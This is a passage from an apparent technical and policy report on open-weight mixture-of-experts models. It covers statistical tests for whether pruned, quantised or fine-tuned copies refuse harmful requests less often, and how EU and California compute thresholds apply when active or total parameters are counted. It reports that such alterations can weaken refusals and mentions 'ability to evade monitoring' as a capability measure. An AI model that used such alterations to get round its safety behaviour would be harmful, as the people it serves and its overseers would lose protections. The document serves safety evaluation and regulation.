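Testing several wordings matters because, when Qwen1.5-MoE ran fewer experts, it showed no net change on plainly worded requests but an 18.4-point rise with the added wording. The last row matters because compressed models can fail even when the request is harmless. Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* describes a one-bit model that answered a Russian prompt with a generalisation about women's emotional intelligence.

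For a fine-tuned or quantised copy, the examiner can calculate the drift in each layer and compare it with the drift between two runs of the original. For a pruned copy, the drift becomes infinite because a deleted expert has a probability of zero, so the examiner can instead count the tokens that keep all, some or none of their original experts. No study has established how much drift is dangerous, so a large drift is a reason to run more tests but does not in itself mean the copy has failed.

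The number of prompts needed depends on how many answers flip in either direction. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a net fall d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the examiner needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{f} + 0.84\sqrt{f - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

prompts, where f is the share of answers that flip. For a five-point fall in refusals, d is 0.05:

| Share of answers that flip | Prompts needed |
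|---|---|
| 5% (all from refusal to compliance) | 155 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 470 |
| 20% | 625 |

Two runs of the unaltered DeepSeek-V2-Lite in the *SafeStart* tests gave different verdicts on 36 of 472 requests, or 7.6 per cent. If a real five-point fall changed the verdict on another 5 per cent, verdicts would differ on 12.6 per cent of requests, and the test would need about 390 harmful requests to detect the fall. Checking three wordings raises this to about 525 requests per wording, because the threshold must be stricter to allow for three chances of a false alarm. An examiner who gave the original and altered models different prompts would need about 685 for each model to detect a fall from 90 to 85 per cent.

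McNemar's test then assesses whether the fall in refusals could be due to chance, by comparing how many requests changed from refused to answered with how many changed the other way. Suppose that, out of 400 requests, the copy answers 35 that the original refused and refuses 15 that the original answered. Refusals have fallen by five percentage points, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only 0.7 per cent of the time. If 60 requests change from refused to answered and 40 change the other way, the fall is still five points, but the probability is 5.7 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

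The copy may be less safe than the original even if the test finds no statistically significant difference. If 7.6 per cent of 390 answers flip and the flips cancel out exactly, the true change could still be about 2.7 percentage points in either direction. The examiner should decide beforehand how large a change is acceptable and check that the whole range of plausible changes falls within that limit. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a limit of three points. Their full test of 1,416 prompts took minutes on a single workstation chip, so there is little reason to skip it for models of that size.

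## Applying legal thresholds based on compute or size

Whether the law requires safety tests on an open-weight model depends largely on how many FLOPs its developer used to train it. The European Union has thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOPs, and California has one at 10²⁶. Estimating an MoE model's training compute from its total parameters instead of its active ones can raise the estimate past two of these thresholds.

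### Where the lines fall

| Where | Training compute | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²³ FLOPs, if the model generates language or turns text into images or video | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model. The developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. |
| EU | 10²⁵ FLOPs | The AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. |
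| California | 10²⁶ operations | The model is a "frontier model". Most duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. |

The AI Act itself sets the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. The 10²³ threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind developers but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. This lower threshold is only a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model can qualify even if it was trained with fewer than 10²³ FLOPs.

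A developer whose model is above the 10²⁵ threshold can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on its safeguards to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 counts compute from initial training and from later fine-tuning and modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the law's revenue test combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act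 that the legislature passed in 2025 used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

These rules can change quickly. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, and California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A developer close to a threshold should check the current text.

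### What an open release exempts a developer from

In the EU, a developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemptions do not apply if the model poses a systemic risk.

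The exemption from appointing a representative matters to the Chinese companies that release most of the large open models, because the Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Uploading the weights to a public repository can count as putting a model on the market.

A model with downloadable weights qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. This excludes research-only licences and those that require extra permission above a certain number of users. The developer can still sell optional services, such as hosting, if the model remains freely available without them.

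California's definitions depend on compute and revenue, so publishing the weights does not take a model outside them.

### Which parameters to count

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the developer judges accurate to within 30 per cent. One approach is to multiply the number of passes through the network during training by the number of operations in each pass. For "some dense" transformers, the Commission gives the shortcut 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

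The guidelines contain no separate rule for MoE models. If a developer put an MoE model's total parameters into the shortcut, the estimate would include operations that the chips never performed. Counting the operations in each pass means using the active parameters instead, as in the compute rule given earlier.

Whether to count active or total parameters can matter even for small models. Ant Group's research model Ling-mini-beta took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train, a twentieth of the 10²³ criterion. Counting all 17.5 billion of its parameters would raise the estimate to 1.05 × 10²³ FLOPs, just above the criterion.

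Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U,$$

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed achieved on average. This formula needs no parameter count, but the result depends heavily on U. Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 5,400 chips that can each perform 989 trillion operations a second. If U is 35 per cent, the total is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If the developer assumes 50 per cent, as the Commission does in its own examples, the total is 1.4 × 10²⁵ and the model crosses the EU line. MoE training often loses time to traffic between chips, so a developer should measure U and not borrow a figure from a dense model.

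Low-precision arithmetic earns no discount, because the Commission counts a four-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just below the EU line

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens before post-training.

| Parameters counted | Calculation | Result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion active (correct) | 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 3% below the EU line |
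| 1.6 trillion total (wrong) | 6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs | Above both the EU and California lines |

DeepSeek's summary gives "more than 32T" tokens for both V4 models, and using 32 trillion would lower the correct estimate for V4-Pro's initial training from 9.7 × 10²⁴ to 9.4 × 10²⁴. Both figures are below 10²⁵, but by less than the 30 per cent error that the Commission allows. If the higher estimate is off by up to that much, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵.

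If the estimate is above about 7.7 × 10²⁴, the model may have crossed the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main training run starts. Developers below the threshold must keep tracking their compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed it or will do so.

### What the estimate leaves out

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, not just the compute used in initial training.

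| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that update the model | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training any existing weights that the model starts from | Training a parent model used for distillation |
| | Training separate reward models |
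| | Failed experiments whose results the developer discards |

V4-Pro is only about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs below the threshold. Generating about 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with V4-Pro, at two FLOPs per active parameter for each token, would be enough to reach it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text and then trains on it, which takes about eight FLOPs per active parameter for each token, so about 760 billion tokens would be enough. These estimates leave out attention's extra arithmetic, which would bring the model to the threshold with fewer tokens.

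DeepSeek's method of post-training makes its training compute harder to count. The company first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. Since the Commission excludes the training of parent models used in distillation, DeepSeek could argue that the specialists' reinforcement learning does not count. All of it would count if DeepSeek had applied the same reinforcement learning directly to the final model. The general rule suggests that it does count, because the specialists clearly contributed to the final model's capabilities, and only the EU's courts can settle which reading is right.

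The rule on existing weights applies to sparse upcycling, so a developer who builds experts from a dense model has to count the compute used to train that model, even if another company trained it.

An outside examiner can check V4-Pro's number of active parameters from the downloaded files, but not the number of training tokens or the amount of post-training. The examiner therefore cannot determine from the initial training alone whether V4-Pro is above or below the legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

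### When Kimi K3 would cross

Moonshot AI has reportedly not disclosed how many tokens it used to train Kimi K3, but the formula also works backwards. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would reach the EU line at

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 104 \text{ billion}} \approx 16 \text{ trillion tokens.}$$

The same calculation for other models shows how much the threshold depends on active parameters:

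| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 303 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 327 trillion | 3,270 trillion |

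If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about twice the EU threshold. That would still be far below California's threshold, which every MoE model in this table would need at least 160 trillion tokens to reach without post-training. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with a quarter of V4-Pro's total parameters, reaches the EU threshold with about an eighth as many tokens as V4-Pro would need.

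The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as work on the same model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so Moonshot must add the compute used for that training to K3's total rather than start again from zero.

### When someone else alters the model

A person or company that modifies someone else's model becomes its legal provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For V4-Pro, a third is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, enough to train the model on about 11 trillion more tokens.

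If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. Oddly, this makes the limit stricter for models classed as less risky. If K3 counts as a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, which allows about 5.3 trillion tokens of further training, but if it does not, the limit is a third of 10²³, which allows only 53 billion.

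The test also misses most alterations that can weaken a model's safety. Deleting experts, running fewer of them per token, rounding the weights and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples all take little or no training compute. Because the one-third test is only an indication, the Commission could still find that such a change significantly altered the risk, but a modifier who looks only at compute would conclude that they have no legal obligations.

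### The case for compute as a first filter

Developers plan their compute before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a large model months before anyone could test it. Compute also combines in one number the arithmetic per token and the amount of text. A developer can calculate it without agreeing with the regulator on a list of dangerous capabilities. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

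A rough threshold does less harm when it only determines which developers must disclose information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. Under such a scheme, missing a dangerous model would harm the public more than unnecessary paperwork would burden a harmless model's developer, which is a reason to set the threshold low.

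### How the link to capability has weakened

MoE designs are one reason compute has become a poorer guide. If the sevenfold efficiency leverage that Tian and colleagues measured in small models held for V4-Pro, a dense model would need about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match it. The law would then presume systemic risk in the dense model but not in V4-Pro, even though the two performed equally well. Nobody has measured leverage at that scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

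In at least one comparison, better training data improved efficiency more than better model designs did. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs 3.7 times. Together, these gains would let a 2025 model match a 2019 model with about a forty-fourth of the compute. The training runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a millionth of the EU threshold, and the tests were fairly easy, so the figures are a poor guide to exact savings at the frontier. But they do show that a fixed compute limit permits more capable models over time.

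The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops frontier models. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress had made training compute an insufficient indicator of capability.

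Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss highly capable models, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He still considers compute essential to AI research, and since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-interest.

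The disclosure says only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. If they did, a 10²⁶ threshold would still cover the models that matter most at first, but it would cover fewer of their successors as training methods improved.

### Whether to lower the line

V4-Pro illustrates the case for a lower threshold. DeepSeek reports that the model's strongest mode beats GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests and estimates that it trails the frontier by three to six months. Yet V4-Pro's initial training used less than a tenth of the compute set by California's threshold.

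The investor David Sacks objects that a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold in a bill Anthropic drafted for the US Congress would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Training costs partly support his objection. At 35 per cent utilisation, the chips in the earlier example would need about 8 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOPs. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $24 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

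A revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups. But it works badly for open-weight models, because a small company can publish a model that millions of people then run, and the company's revenue is a poor guide to the harm they could do with it.

### Adding capability tests or total size

Kaplan wants developers to combine several measures, which Radar Digital lists as a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work.

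The best argument for testing finished models is that reinforcement learning can improve them a great deal without changing measures of their initial training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse initial loss than GPT-4.5, but scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. These comparisons use loss rather than compute, and the index scores came from differing test set-ups, but they still show why a regulator should not judge a model by its initial training alone.

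Capability tests also have weaknesses. Scores can vary with the hardware, the serving software and the number of attempts, and a developer that tests too little may miss capabilities the model has. The regulator also has to keep replacing tests once models can pass them. Compute thresholds avoid these problems, so tests should supplement them rather than replace them. The EU can already combine the two because the Commission can designate a capable model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

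Total size has a clear advantage for open-weight models because anyone can check it from the download without the developer's records. It also adds information that compute doesn't provide, because MoE models with more total parameters usually predict text better for the same training compute. The AI Act already lists the number of parameters among the criteria for designating a model.

However, total size would make a poor legal threshold. A threshold of one trillion parameters would have covered the largest of Google's Switch Transformers in 2021 but would not cover DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and, according to DeepSeek, reasons about as well as GPT-5.2 when given enough time. Developers could also get below the threshold by deleting experts, which can leave some abilities, such as coding, almost intact.

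For an open-weight model near a threshold, the most useful extra requirement is a capability test before release. If later tests find a danger, a company that serves a model only from its own machines can add safeguards or withdraw it, but a developer cannot do either to copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.
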